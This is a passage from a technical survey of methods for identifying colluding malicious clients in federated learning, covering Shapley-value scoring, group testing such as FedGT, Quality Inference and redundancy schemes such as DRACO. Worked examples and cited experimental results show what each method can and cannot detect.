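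Calculating an exact Shapley value may require training a model for every coalition of clients, and 15 clients can form 2^15, or 32,768, coalitions. If each training run takes an hour, a single computer would need about 3.7 years, and every additional client doubles the work. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) ran experiments with 15 clients and considered the exact calculation infeasible.

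The server can reduce the number of coalitions it evaluates by drawing some orders at random and averaging a client's effect over them. In the example, a colluder's effect is 1 in a fifth of all orders and 0 in the rest, so 100 orders give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 0.04. The estimate will usually fall between 0.12 and 0.28, and the server needs at most about 1,400 coalition models. With only ten orders, each colluder has an 11% chance of scoring zero because it never arrives third.

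*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) pairs each order with its reverse to reduce the sampling error. This helps if a client with a large effect in one order has a small effect in the other, but not when any three of five colluders are enough to produce the joint effect, because the colluder who arrives third is also third in the reverse order.

Errors in v also affect Shapley values. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022) proves that the error in a client's Shapley value is at most a weighted average of the errors in its coalition comparisons. Each comparison involves two measurements, so if each measurement can be off by 0.1, an honest client's score can be off by 0.2, which is as large as a colluder's entire share.

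### Reusing stored updates

A server that has kept the clients' updates can avoid retraining. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) describes how to simulate training by a coalition after the fact by applying only its members' stored updates. But the members computed those updates in response to a model that clients outside the coalition had also influenced.

A toy model with one parameter shows the error. The best value for an honest client's data is 1, so the client sends 1 minus the current value, while an attacker always sends −1. The parameter starts at 0 and stays there for the first two rounds because the updates of 1 and −1 cancel out. If the server replays only the honest client's two updates, it gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If the honest client had trained alone, it would have reached 1 in the first round and sent 0 in the second.

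Another approach scores clients separately in each round. The server applies different subsets of that round's updates to the actual shared model from the start of the round, then sums or averages each client's scores over all rounds. This uses the correct starting point but can miss lasting effects. Once a backdoor is in the shared model, every subset in the next round is applied to a model that already contains it, so removing the colluders' latest updates may change very little.

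*GTG-Shapley* (2021) also rebuilds coalition models from stored updates, and it stops evaluating clients in a given order once the remaining gain is small. According to Pejo and colleagues, it skips whole rounds in which the model barely improves. This saves time when the aim is to reward accuracy, but the method could skip a round in which an attacker plants a backdoor without affecting accuracy.

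*Secure-CHG* (2026) avoids coalition models by choosing a quadratic formula for v and deriving each client's Shapley value directly from it. These values are exact for that formula, but the formula may describe the harm poorly. Influence scores, which estimate a client's effect from gradients, are another shortcut. The section on tracing a failure of the deployed model covers them.

All of this requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out that only the client itself can then subtract its update from the total, so leave-one-out becomes self-evaluation. A colluder could report a false score that makes its update look harmless.

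For their alternative, the Everybody-Else score, each client reports how much the full model outperforms one with only its own update, and how much a model without its update outperforms the starting model. A client's score combines everyone else's reports, because that client is the only one whose update contributes to all of them. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients do not collude. If five colluders all understated their reports, five false reports would lower each honest client's score, but only four would lower each colluder's.

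### Tests with malicious clients

FedSV, a system by Otmani and colleagues, detects malicious clients using estimated Shapley values, with v measured on test data. In each round, the server updates a running score for every client, splits the scores into a high and a low group, and leaves the clients in the low group out of the model. They tested it on handwritten digits with 20 clients, each holding only three of the ten digits. Between 4 and 10 of the clients were malicious and reversed the sign of their models' parameters.

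The resulting models were about as accurate as models trained without an attack, even when half the clients were malicious. Otmani and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it kept at least 80% of the accuracy without an attack, and FedSV did so in every run. They did not report how many honest clients it excluded. They set the rule's optional penalty for splitting the scores to zero. Splitting unequal scores into two groups always reduces the variation within each group, so without a penalty FedSV, like SHERPA, would exclude at least one client in every round.

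*SI-ChainFL* (2026), a system for sharing high-speed rail data, also removes clients with low Shapley-based scores. It made little difference to accuracy when few clients were malicious.

Pejo and colleagues found much weaker evidence that such scores can identify an attacker. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with five clients, one with false labels, and compared GTG-Shapley with a score based on the cosine similarity between a client's update and the combined update. The scores add up to 1, and a higher score means a more useful client. They repeated the test with two aggregation rules meant to resist attacks. Krum uses the single update closest to its neighbours, and Zeno keeps the updates that most improve results on trusted data.

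| Aggregation rule | GTG-Shapley, honest clients | GTG-Shapley, attacker | Similarity, honest clients | Similarity, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.191–0.222 | 0.192 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Krum | 0.194–0.207 | 0.198 | 0.200–0.211 | 0.173 |
| Zeno | 0.186–0.209 | 0.210 | 0.206–0.208 | 0.172 |

GTG-Shapley never gave the attacker the lowest score, and under Zeno gave the attacker the highest. Its scores typically varied by about 0.04 between runs, more than the gap between the attacker and most honest clients. Similarity identified the attacker every time, although the data was IID, which is the easier case.

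The type of attack may explain part of the difference from FedSV. Reversing a model's parameters does obvious damage to accuracy, while false labels from one client in five may do little. Neither experiment shows how well Shapley scores find a group that plants a backdoor. Pejo and colleagues had only one attacker, and Otmani and colleagues report similar results for backdoors but give no figures.

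### From contribution to guilt

A contribution score can measure label noise accurately and still point to an innocent client. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo gave 15 clients steadily increasing shares of wrong labels and checked whether contribution scores ranked them correctly. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and the true amounts of noise was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. A server that treated the lowest score as a sign of malice would therefore accuse the client with the worst labels, whether they came from sabotage or careless annotation. With non-IID data, the correlation fell to about 0.6. The paper's main method, Quality Inference, compares groups of clients and belongs with the group tests.

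Otmani and colleagues acknowledge that unusual data can have the same effect. *Secure-CHG* gives extra weight to "hardness", roughly how difficult a client's examples are for the model, on the grounds that malicious examples remain hard throughout training. But an honest hospital's scans of a rare disease might also remain hard.

A client can even have a low score because another client lowered it. Pejo and colleagues designed an attack in which one client crafts its update to reduce a chosen victim's score. The attacker could see the other clients' updates and needed only 1–3% of the server's test data. The attack changed the victim's score significantly in every test with non-IID data. However, the attacker's own score fell further than the victim's, and repeating the attack damaged the model enough for ordinary monitoring to reveal it.

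Colluders can score well. Suppose the five colluders train on good data and add a few triggered examples. If each of the 15 clients improves accuracy equally, a Shapley value based on accuracy gives them all the same score. One based on the backdoor's success gives each colluder 1/5 and each honest client 0. Clients can also deliberately raise their scores. In another of Pejo and colleagues' attacks, a client optimised its update on the server's test data, which inflated its score and also improved the shared model.

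The server's choice of which outcome to measure therefore matters a great deal. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scored the same clients on accuracy, fairness between groups, resistance to random noise and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model. Most correlations between the accuracy scores and the others were close to zero, and some clients that helped accuracy harmed another property. None of the clients was malicious, but there is no reason to expect accuracy to be a better guide to backdoors.

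When v is used to assign blame, it should measure the specific harm. For a backdoor, the server can measure how often the model gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger, then subtract how often it gives that answer to the same inputs without the trigger. If an honest client's poor labels make the model call 12% of cars birds with or without the trigger, the difference is zero. If colluders raise the rate to 70% with the trigger and leave it at 2% without it, the difference is 68 percentage points. Pejo uses a similar precaution and counts an attack as successful only on inputs that the model would otherwise classify correctly.

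The server can measure this only after it has found the trigger, or at least some inputs on which the model fails. Even then, if the trigger is a natural feature such as the colour green, an honest client that has mislabelled its green cars pushes the model in the same direction as the colluders.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their degree of responsibility, but define a separate degree of blame that accounts for what someone knew before acting. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may be fully responsible for the death but bear no blame if the doctor had no reason to expect the side effect. A court may also ask what the doctor should have known. For a hospital with bad labels, blame depends on how it checked its data and whether anyone had warned it, and its updates don't show either.

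## Testing overlapping groups of clients

Most of the methods so far need each client's individual update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Group testing is a compromise in which the server sees only the combined updates of small, overlapping groups of clients, checks which of these look harmful, and works out from the pattern which clients are responsible.

### The idea of group testing

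Group testing goes back to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman on finding the defective members of a large population. Suppose one of 100 people has an infection. A laboratory can mix their blood samples into ten pools of ten, test the pools, and test each person in the positive pool. This takes 20 tests instead of 100.

In that procedure, the laboratory waits for the first results before it chooses the second batch of tests. In a non-adaptive design, it fixes all the pools in advance and puts some people in several of them. A negative pool clears everyone in it, and the overlaps help narrow down who is infected among the rest. Either way, pooling saves tests only when infections are rare, because if many people are infected, most pools test positive and clear nobody.

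FedGT applies a non-adaptive design to federated learning. Xhemrishi and colleagues built it for cross-silo training with an honest-but-curious server, which follows the procedure but may try to learn about clients' data from what it receives.

### How FedGT works

The method has five steps:

1. The server assigns n clients to m overlapping groups. It records them in an assignment matrix A, which has a row for each group, a column for each client, and a 1 wherever a client belongs to a group.
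2. In a test round, each group runs secure aggregation separately, so the server learns one combined model per group.
3. The server tests each combined model and marks the group as passed or failed.
4. From all the results together, it calculates how likely each client is to be malicious. This step is called decoding.
5. It excludes the accused clients and continues with secure aggregation among the rest.

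The server needs a small set of labelled validation data for the test (100 images in the experiments). It calculates two numbers for each group. One is the combined model's performance on these images, such as its accuracy or, for a targeted attack, the share of images with the attacked label that it classifies correctly. The other is the first principal component (the combination that varies most) of the weights in the model's last layer. Xhemrishi and colleagues observed that groups with the same number of malicious clients tend to have similar values.

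The server then plots each group as a point and clusters the points. Groups in the cluster with the best average performance pass, and the rest fail. The silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster quality, determines whether there is more than one cluster, and the Dunn index, another such measure, determines how many.

Under a targeted attack, this test gave wrong results 9.16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 19.53% of the time on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion images. If the errors were independent, all eight tests would be right in only 46% of rounds on CIFAR-10 and 18% on ISIC2019.

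The decoder therefore treats each result as evidence rather than fact. It assumes that any test has a 5% chance of being wrong, and calculates for each client i

L(i) = log [ P(i is honest | t) / P(i is malicious | t) ]

where t is the list of test results. A low L(i) means that the client is probably malicious. In principle, the calculation adds up the probabilities of all possible sets of colluders. An algorithm from coding theory shortens it by merging sets that would produce the same results, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of tests. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider this exact decoder impractical for networks of thousands of clients.

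FedGT has two rules for turning these values into accusations:

- The count rule (FedGT-n̂m in the paper) estimates the number of colluders from the number of groups that pass. It then accuses that many clients, starting with the lowest L(i).
- The threshold rule (FedGT-Δ) accuses every client whose L(i) is below a threshold. The server chooses the threshold in advance by simulating error-free tests and minimising the average of the two error rates.

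### An example with five clients

Xhemrishi and colleagues give an example with five clients and two groups, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. The rows of the assignment matrix are 1 1 0 1 0 and 0 1 1 0 1.

Suppose the tests are reliable and only the first group fails. Clients 2, 3 and 5 are in the second group, which passed, so the colluders must be client 1, client 4 or both.

If both groups fail, 25 of the 32 possible sets remain. Client 2 is in both groups and could alone explain both failures, so all 16 sets that include it are possible. The other nine combine at least one of clients 1 and 4 with at least one of clients 3 and 5.

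The next table shows the probability that each client is malicious, assuming that tests have a 5% error rate and that each client has a one in five chance of being malicious before any test.

| Result | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first group fails | 49% | 5% | 2% | 49% | 2% |
| Both groups fail | 32% | 62% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

In the first case, the count rule gives an estimate of one colluder but no basis for choosing between clients 1 and 4. The threshold rule can only flag both or neither. In the second case, client 2 is the main suspect only because it belongs to both groups. If clients 1 and 3 were the real colluders and client 2 were honest, client 2 would still look more suspicious than either of them.

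### What the server learns about each client

FedGT's group size determines the balance between privacy and identification. The server sees each client's update when every group has one client, as in ordinary federated learning, but when all the clients are in a single group, full secure aggregation shows it only their combined update, so it cannot tell them apart.

Overlapping groups can expose a single client's update even when every group contains more than one client. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the groups are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The server receives sums of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. It can recover client 1's exact update, 0.2, by adding the first and third sums, subtracting the second and halving the result.

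Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients whose updates remain in any non-zero result of scaling, adding and subtracting the group sums. In coding theory terms, r is the smallest number of non-zero entries in any non-zero combination of the rows of A. It is 1 in the example with three pairs. In the five-client example it is 3, because each sum covers three clients, and combining the two sums can cancel out client 2 but leaves the other four.

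In the main experiment, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, and r was 4. Groups of four protect privacy less than a single group of 15. If three members of a group share their updates with the server, it can subtract them from the group's aggregate to recover the fourth member's update. Under full secure aggregation, 14 clients would have to share theirs.

### How many sets eight tests can tell apart

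Eight tests that each pass or fail have 2^8, or 256, possible outcomes. With 15 clients, there are 121 possible sets of up to two colluders, so the outcomes could in principle distinguish them all. But there are 576 sets of up to three, so some sets must share an outcome even if every test is correct, and no decoder can tell those sets apart.

A decoder that outputs one set of clients for each outcome can correctly identify at most 256 sets. If there are exactly three colluders and all 455 possible sets are equally likely, it outputs the right set at most 56% of the time. With exactly five colluders, there are 3,003 equally likely sets and the limit is 8.5%.

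More tests would help, but distinguishing all 4,944 possible sets of up to five colluders among 15 clients takes at least 13 tests, only two fewer than testing each client individually. Identifying up to two colluders among 100 clients also takes at least 13 tests. Group testing therefore saves the most work when colluders are rare.

The threshold rule's simulated errors follow this pattern. Xhemrishi and colleagues report a weighted error, the average of the false accusation and miss figures. They divide both figures by all 15 clients, so multiplying the weighted error by 30 gives the average number of misclassified clients. The simulations use a test error rate of 5%.

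| Colluders | Possible sets of that size | Groups expected to contain no colluder | Weighted error | Clients classified wrongly | Weighted error if nobody is accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5.9 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 105 | 4.2 of 8 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 455 | 2.9 of 8 | 0.07 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1,365 | 1.9 of 8 | 0.14 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 1.2 of 8 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.17 |

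The method is nearly perfect with one or two colluders but gets worse from three onwards, because different sets of colluders can then produce the same outcomes. With four colluders it makes slightly more errors than a server that accuses nobody, and with five only slightly fewer. However, such a server misses every colluder, while the threshold rule tends to catch them but also accuses several honest clients.

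If every group fails, FedGT flags every client as malicious. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore look for designs in which randomly placed colluders have at most a 20% chance of contaminating every group. Their eight-group design meets this limit for up to five colluders.

### Honest clients that no group clears

If the tests are reliable, a disjunct design can avoid false accusations. A design is d-disjunct if, for any d clients, every other client belongs to at least one group that contains none of them. So if at most d clients collude, every honest client is in at least one group that passes. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) states the condition as no non-defective item appearing only in positive tests. To decode the results, the server clears every member of a passing group and accuses everyone else.

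The main experiment's design cannot be 2-disjunct. Its eight groups of four have 32 places for 15 clients, or about 2.1 each, so at least one client belongs to no more than two groups. If that client is honest, one colluder in each of its groups is enough to make them all fail, which leaves no passing group to clear the client.

Xhemrishi and colleagues took their assignment matrix from a type of error-correcting code called a BCH code. In its textbook form, the first group is {1, 2, 4, 8} and each later group moves every number up by one, ending with {8, 9, 11, 15}. Suppose clients 1 and 3 collude. The first three groups fail:

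- {1, 2, 4, 8} contains client 1.
- {2, 3, 5, 9} contains client 3.
- {3, 4, 6, 10} contains client 3.

The other five groups pass, which clears every client except 1, 2 and 3. Client 3 must be guilty, because every other member of the third group is cleared. But the results would be the same whether the guilty clients were {1, 3}, {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3}, so they can't distinguish honest client 2 from guilty client 1. Having more possible outcomes than possible guilty sets is therefore necessary for exact identification, but not sufficient.

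Colluders have an even easier task if they can choose their positions. In this layout, every one of the eight groups contains client 5, 6 or 8, so three colluders in those positions would make every group fail. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest sharing the matrix with clients for transparency. If the server does this, it should assign clients to columns at random.

Stronger guarantees need many more groups. Shangguan and Ge (2015), in *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices*, proved that a d-disjunct design with fewer groups than clients needs at least ((15 + √33)/24) × d² groups, or about 0.86 × d². For five colluders, this is 22 groups. With only 15 clients, such a design therefore can't use fewer tests than checking each client individually, and individual checks would give up secure aggregation altogether.

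A server could accept a weaker guarantee. *Efficient designs for threshold group testing without gap* (2024) describes list-disjunct matrices, some of which produce a list of at most 2k items that includes every positive one, where k is the maximum number of positives. For five colluders, the list could contain ten clients, half of them honest. The server could use such a list to decide whom to investigate, but it would be poor grounds for expelling anyone.

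### Stopping the attack at the expense of honest clients

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT against clients who swap labels in their training data. On CIFAR-10, the colluders labelled horses as deer. On ISIC2019, they labelled melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as harmless moles. The server ran the group test only once, in the fifth round, and excluded the flagged clients from then on.

The table shows the results with five colluders among 15 clients. Attack success is the share of horse or melanoma images to which the final model assigns the attacker's label. RFA, a robust aggregation method, replaces the average with an approximate geometric median and does not identify colluders. The "perfect knowledge" row shows the results when the server excludes exactly the five colluders.

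| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ISIC2019, attack success | ISIC2019, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.40% | 78.12% | 38.70% | 60.30% |
| RFA | 25.16% | 79.67% | 38.47% | 61.73% |
| FedGT, count rule | 18.62% | 79.54% | 22.66% | 61.41% |
| FedGT, threshold rule | 5.32% | 76.53% | 17.69% | 54.90% |
| Perfect knowledge | 3.74% | 80.54% | 20.01% | 61.01% |

These figures come from the preprint's tables. For CIFAR-10, the text of the 2025 published version gives the same values for RFA and the threshold rule, but both it and the preprint's text give 18.32% for the count rule. The difference is too small to matter, since the count rule's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points.

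The threshold rule nearly eliminates the attack on CIFAR-10, but the model is 4 percentage points less accurate than with perfect knowledge, and also less accurate than with no defence. On ISIC2019 the loss is about 6 points, which Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute to excluding too many clients. The count rule preserves accuracy better but leaves some colluders in, because their number is harder to estimate as more groups fail. With only three colluders on CIFAR-10, both rules cut attack success from 17.6% without a defence to between 4% and 5%, and the count rule reduces accuracy by almost nothing.

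The published version also gives measured weighted errors for these attacks, averaged over different numbers of colluders. The count rule had an error of 8.78% on CIFAR-10 and 8.83% on ISIC2019, which means it misclassified about 2.6 of the 15 clients in both cases. The threshold rule had an error of 13.80% on CIFAR-10 (4.1 clients) and 19.83% on ISIC2019 (5.9 clients). Accusing nobody would give a weighted error of 8.3% if the average includes runs without colluders and 10% if it does not. FedGT clearly reduces the damage from an attack, but these figures give little reason to trust its individual accusations.

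In some results on ISIC2019, FedGT's threshold rule had a lower attack success than a server that excluded exactly the malicious clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that the clients' data differed greatly, and that some honest clients (particularly numbers 4 and 10) biased the model towards certain labels. The model improved when FedGT mistook some of these clients for malicious ones and excluded them.

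The same thing happened when nobody attacked. The undefended model misclassified about 26% of melanomas as moles, and FedGT reduced this to 16% under either rule. That helps patients, but every client FedGT excluded was honest. Such errors are probably unavoidable with the ISIC2019 settings, because Xhemrishi and colleagues turned off the check for a single cluster. The server therefore presumably always finds at least two clusters and marks at least one group as failing its test.

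FedGT also worked with 30 clients, six of them colluding, tested in 12 groups of six. The threshold rule stopped the label-swapping attack nearly as well as perfect knowledge of the colluders would have. Twelve tests have only 4,096 possible outcomes, while there are 593,775 possible sets of six colluders, so no decoder could name the exact set more than 0.7% of the time. A server can therefore stop an attack without knowing exactly who took part, if excluding honest clients too is acceptable.

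### Scoring clients by the rounds they join

Quality Inference gets similar information without setting up special groups. When only some of the clients take part in each round, the server can still see who took part and how much the model improved, even with secure aggregation. If every client had a fixed quality and a round's improvement were the average quality of its participants, each round would give the server one equation, and with enough rounds it could solve for each client's quality.

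Real training is too noisy for that, so *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) uses three simple scoring rules. The rules are based on the expectation that each round will improve the model a little less than the one before.

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its participants gain a point.
- In the same situation, the participants of the previous round lose a point.
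- If a round makes the model worse, its participants lose a point.

Suppose four rounds change accuracy by +5, +3, +4 and −1 percentage points. The third round improves accuracy more than the second, so its participants gain a point and the second round's participants lose one. The fourth round's participants also lose a point. An honest client may lose points because it shared a round with a malicious one, but its partners vary over many rounds, so these chance losses should even out.

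In tests on IID data with 5, 25 and 100 clients, the scores ranked clients by label quality better than chance in every setting, though less accurately with more clients. The researchers regard the ability to rank clients this way as a privacy leak, "a bug, rather than a feature" of federated learning. They suggest remedies such as hiding participants' identities, which would also prevent the server from using the scores to find colluders.

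### Repeated tests and non-IID data

*Detect & Score*, by Xhemrishi and colleagues, adapts Quality Inference to cross-silo training and compares it with FedGT. In cross-silo training, all the clients take part in every round, so the server cannot compare random selections of them. Instead, it compares FedGT's overlapping groups, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds. The paper also extends both methods to test in every round after the first and combine the results.

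They changed the groups from round to round because repeating the same ones gave no improvement. The counting argument suggests that this is because two possible sets of colluders can produce the same results with one set of groups. Repeating the test can then correct random errors but will never distinguish the two sets, though testing different groups may.

The experiments again used 15 clients, and the colluders shifted every label in their data by one. The researchers measured detection by the F1 score:

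F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m)

where c is the number of colluders caught, f the number of honest clients accused and m the number of colluders missed. The next table gives the scores after 20 rounds with five colluders. The last column compares clients' individual models with the combined update by cosine similarity, which requires access to the individual models.

| Data | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, many rounds | Quality Inference, many rounds | Cosine similarity |
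|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| ISIC2019, non-IID | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Repeated testing makes FedGT almost perfect on IID data, but its score falls to 0.50 on non-IID CIFAR-10. A server that accused all 15 clients would get the same score, since 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.50.

Quality Inference does much better, with a score of 0.84. A server would get about the same score by naming all five colluders and two honest clients, a false accusation rate of 20%. Other combinations of errors could give a similar score, and the paper does not report missed colluders and false accusations separately. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

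FedGT's test probably explains most of the gap. It assumes that honest groups behave alike, and Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge in the FedGT paper that this assumption doesn't hold when clients' data differs. An honest client with unusual data can make all of its groups fail the test. Quality Inference only compares groups with one another, so a client's score depends on many small differences instead of a few pass-or-fail decisions about whether a group is clean.

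Quality Inference also beat cosine similarity on both non-IID data sets, even though secure aggregation hid the individual models from it. On these data sets, the performance of groups was evidently more informative than the direction of individual models.

Repeated testing weakens FedGT's privacy guarantee, which is proved only for the sums from a single round. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that a client's model hardly changes between rounds late in training, so a curious server could combine sums from neighbouring rounds as if they came from the same one. With eight groups per round, two rounds give the server 16 sums drawn from the same 15 clients' nearly constant models. If enough of those sums are independent, the server can approximate every client's model. Designing groups that prevent this remains an open problem.

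### Harm that needs several colluders in one group

FedGT assumes that a single malicious client is enough to make a group fail its test. This is reasonable when every colluder swaps the same labels, but not when colluders split a backdoor into parts that must all be present for it to work.

In the five-client example, suppose clients 1 and 3 each plant half of a backdoor. They never share a group, so neither group's model contains the whole backdoor. Both groups pass the test, which clears every client, but the backdoor works in the full model.

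The main experiment's design would have the same problem. A group of four contains six pairs of clients, so eight groups contain at most 48 of the 105 possible pairs. Two colluders placed at random would have no group in common more than half the time. A backdoor split among three clients would have all its parts in one group in at most 32 of 455 cases, or 7%, and a backdoor split among five could never fit into a group of four.

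Mathematicians call this problem group testing for complexes, where a complex is a combination of items that gives a positive result only when all of them are in the same pool. A negative result therefore clears only the combinations in the pool, not its individual members. In the related problem of threshold group testing, a test is positive if the pool contains at least u positive items. *Improved non-adaptive algorithms for threshold group testing with a gap* (2020) represents the candidates as a network that links items in sets of u, and searches for the positive combinations.

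Such a search requires different groups. A server would need at least 18 groups of four, more than the number of clients, to put every pair of 15 clients together. Larger groups contain more pairs (28 in a group of eight) and give more privacy. But they are more likely to contain a colluder whose updates do harm without a partner. If there are such colluders, most large groups fail the test, and the server cannot clear anyone in a group that fails. The server has to choose a group size without knowing which kind of attack it faces.

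### Colluders that behave well during tests

A single test round can also miss colluders who send honest updates in that round. Clients would probably notice the test because they would run secure aggregation with three partners instead of 14.

Xhemrishi and colleagues largely exclude this possibility by assuming that colluders poison their data before training starts and cannot change their behaviour later. They argue that this is the realistic threat among established institutions. In an appendix, they test an attack in which the colluders choose new false labels in every round but never pause. An intruder with lasting access to a hospital's systems could pause the attack.

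*EnCAgg* (2026) studies colluders who decide separately in each round whether to attack or to send genuine updates to gain trust. This makes detection harder for FedGT, because a group containing a colluder that isn't attacking will usually pass, and the decoder treats a pass as strong evidence of innocence. Under the assumed 5% error rate, a single pass can multiply the odds that a client is innocent by up to 19. If the server adds up evidence over many rounds, passes from colluders' honest rounds can offset the evidence against them when they attack.

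Testing in random rounds offers limited protection. Jia and colleagues found that colluders can sustain a backdoor by attacking together in one round out of five. At that rate, a single random test has an 80% chance of finding them all honest. Ten tests would catch at least one attack 89% of the time, but on average eight of the ten would still count in the colluders' favour.

*EnCAgg* screens each round's updates by comparing them with those of a few clients that the server knows to be honest, so it does not rely on a colluder's past behaviour. However, it requires trusted clients and access to individual updates, which FedGT was designed to do without.

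## Repeating computations to expose false results

If two clients run the same computation on the same data, they should return the same update. A server that can arrange this can check an update by having someone repeat the work and comparing the results, so it does not need to judge whether the update looks suspicious.

In ordinary federated learning, nobody else can repeat a client's training because each client keeps its data private. The method applies when clients share their data or train on public data, and especially when the organisers supply the data and pay others for computing, as in the training of Covenant-72B. A server could give hospitals a public data set as a test, but a hospital that passed could still cheat when training on its own patients' records.

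When the server chooses the data, repeating the computation also exposes data poisoning, because a client that swaps labels before training returns a wrong update. Gupta and Vaidya (2019) note in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* that when the data is private, the server would also have to validate the data behind each update, which usually takes a lot of work. Repetition does not help if the shared data is poisoned, since every honest client would then compute the same harmful update.

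### Outvoting the colluders

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the same work to enough clients that colluders can never win a vote. To withstand s colluders, the server splits the clients into groups of 2s + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same data. It accepts each group's majority answer, then adds up the accepted answers.

With two colluders (s = 2), 15 clients form three groups of five, and every client in a group repeats the same computation. Even if both colluders are in the same group, the three honest clients outvote them. Four copies would not be enough, because two colluders could agree on a false answer and tie with two honest clients. Chen and colleagues prove that 2s + 1 copies are the minimum for recovering the correct total when the server does none of the training itself. The proof holds even if colluders have unlimited computing power, know all the data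 and the defence, and communicate freely.

The resulting model is identical to one trained without an attack, whereas a median or trimmed mean only approximates it. However, clients do five times the work.

The vote also identifies clients that return false answers, since they disagree with the majority, but only if colluders are a minority in every group. Suppose the server plans for two colluders and there are three. If it assigns the 15 clients to groups at random, all three colluders end up in the same group in 30 of 455 cases, or 6.6%. They can then win the vote, and the server will accuse two honest clients. If the server reshuffles the groups every round, there is a 74% chance that the three colluders share a group at least once in 20 rounds.

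### Letting the server settle disputes

The server needs fewer copies of each computation if it does a little of the training itself. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny et al., 2023) showed that s + 1 copies are then enough. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny et al., 2024) gives a fuller account.

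If at most s clients collude, at least one of the s + 1 clients with the same data is honest, so any false answer contradicts at least one correct answer. To find out which answer is false, the server can narrow the disagreement down to one small piece of the data and compute that piece itself.

The following example has three clients, two of them colluding, and a model with a single parameter. All three process the same eight pieces of data, and the table shows the result each client claims for each piece.

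| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 (honest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| Client 2 (colluder) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 34 |
| Client 3 (colluder) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

At first the server sees only the totals. It picks two clients that disagree, here clients 1 and 2, and searches for the source of the difference:

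1. It asks both for the sum of pieces 1 to 4. Both answer 10, so they must disagree about pieces 5 to 8.
2. It asks for the sum of pieces 5 and 6. The answers are 7 and 17.
3. It asks for piece 5. Both answer 5, so they disagree about piece 6, where client 1 claims 2 and client 2 claims 12.
4. It computes piece 6 itself, gets 2, and excludes client 2.

The server then compares clients 1 and 3 in the same way, finds that they disagree about piece 3, computes that piece itself, and excludes client 3. The three clients and the server have processed 26 pieces in total. DRACO would have needed five clients and 40 pieces.

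The saving grows with the amount of data, because each search halves the disputed part at every step. Hofmeister and colleagues calculate the computation and communication needed with ten colluders and 10,000 pieces of data. Each search takes at most 14 steps, and the server recomputes at most ten pieces, while every client computes 10,000. Clients send 48% less to the server in total than with DRACO, mainly because 11 clients send full updates instead of 21. The searches need few messages because clients can answer for a single parameter on which their totals differ.

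A server can also trade extra copies for fewer recomputations. With s + u copies, it needs at most s/u recomputations, rounded down. For two colluders, this gives three options:

| Copies of each piece | Honest copies guaranteed | Recomputations by the server, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

When four clients run the same computation and two of them collude, the server can reject any answer that only one client supports, because the two honest clients always agree. The colluders therefore have to support the same false answer, and a single recomputation exposes both. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that no scheme that groups clients in this way can guarantee the right result with fewer recomputations.

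*Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to clients whose data overlaps only partly. The server can't compare two such clients directly, so it combines the answers within overlapping groups. The groups should all give the same total, and if they don't, the server searches for the piece on which they disagree.

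### Why agreement is not enough

All these guarantees depend on an upper limit on the number of colluders. If all three clients with the same data collude, they can return the same false total, leaving no disagreement for the server to investigate. Three matching answers prove that the result is correct only if the server knows that at least one of the clients is honest.

Spot checks have the same weakness. Suppose 5 of 15 clients collude and the server checks each client's work by having one other client, chosen at random, repeat it. A colluder's work has a 4 in 14 (29%) chance of going to a fellow colluder, who can confirm the false result.

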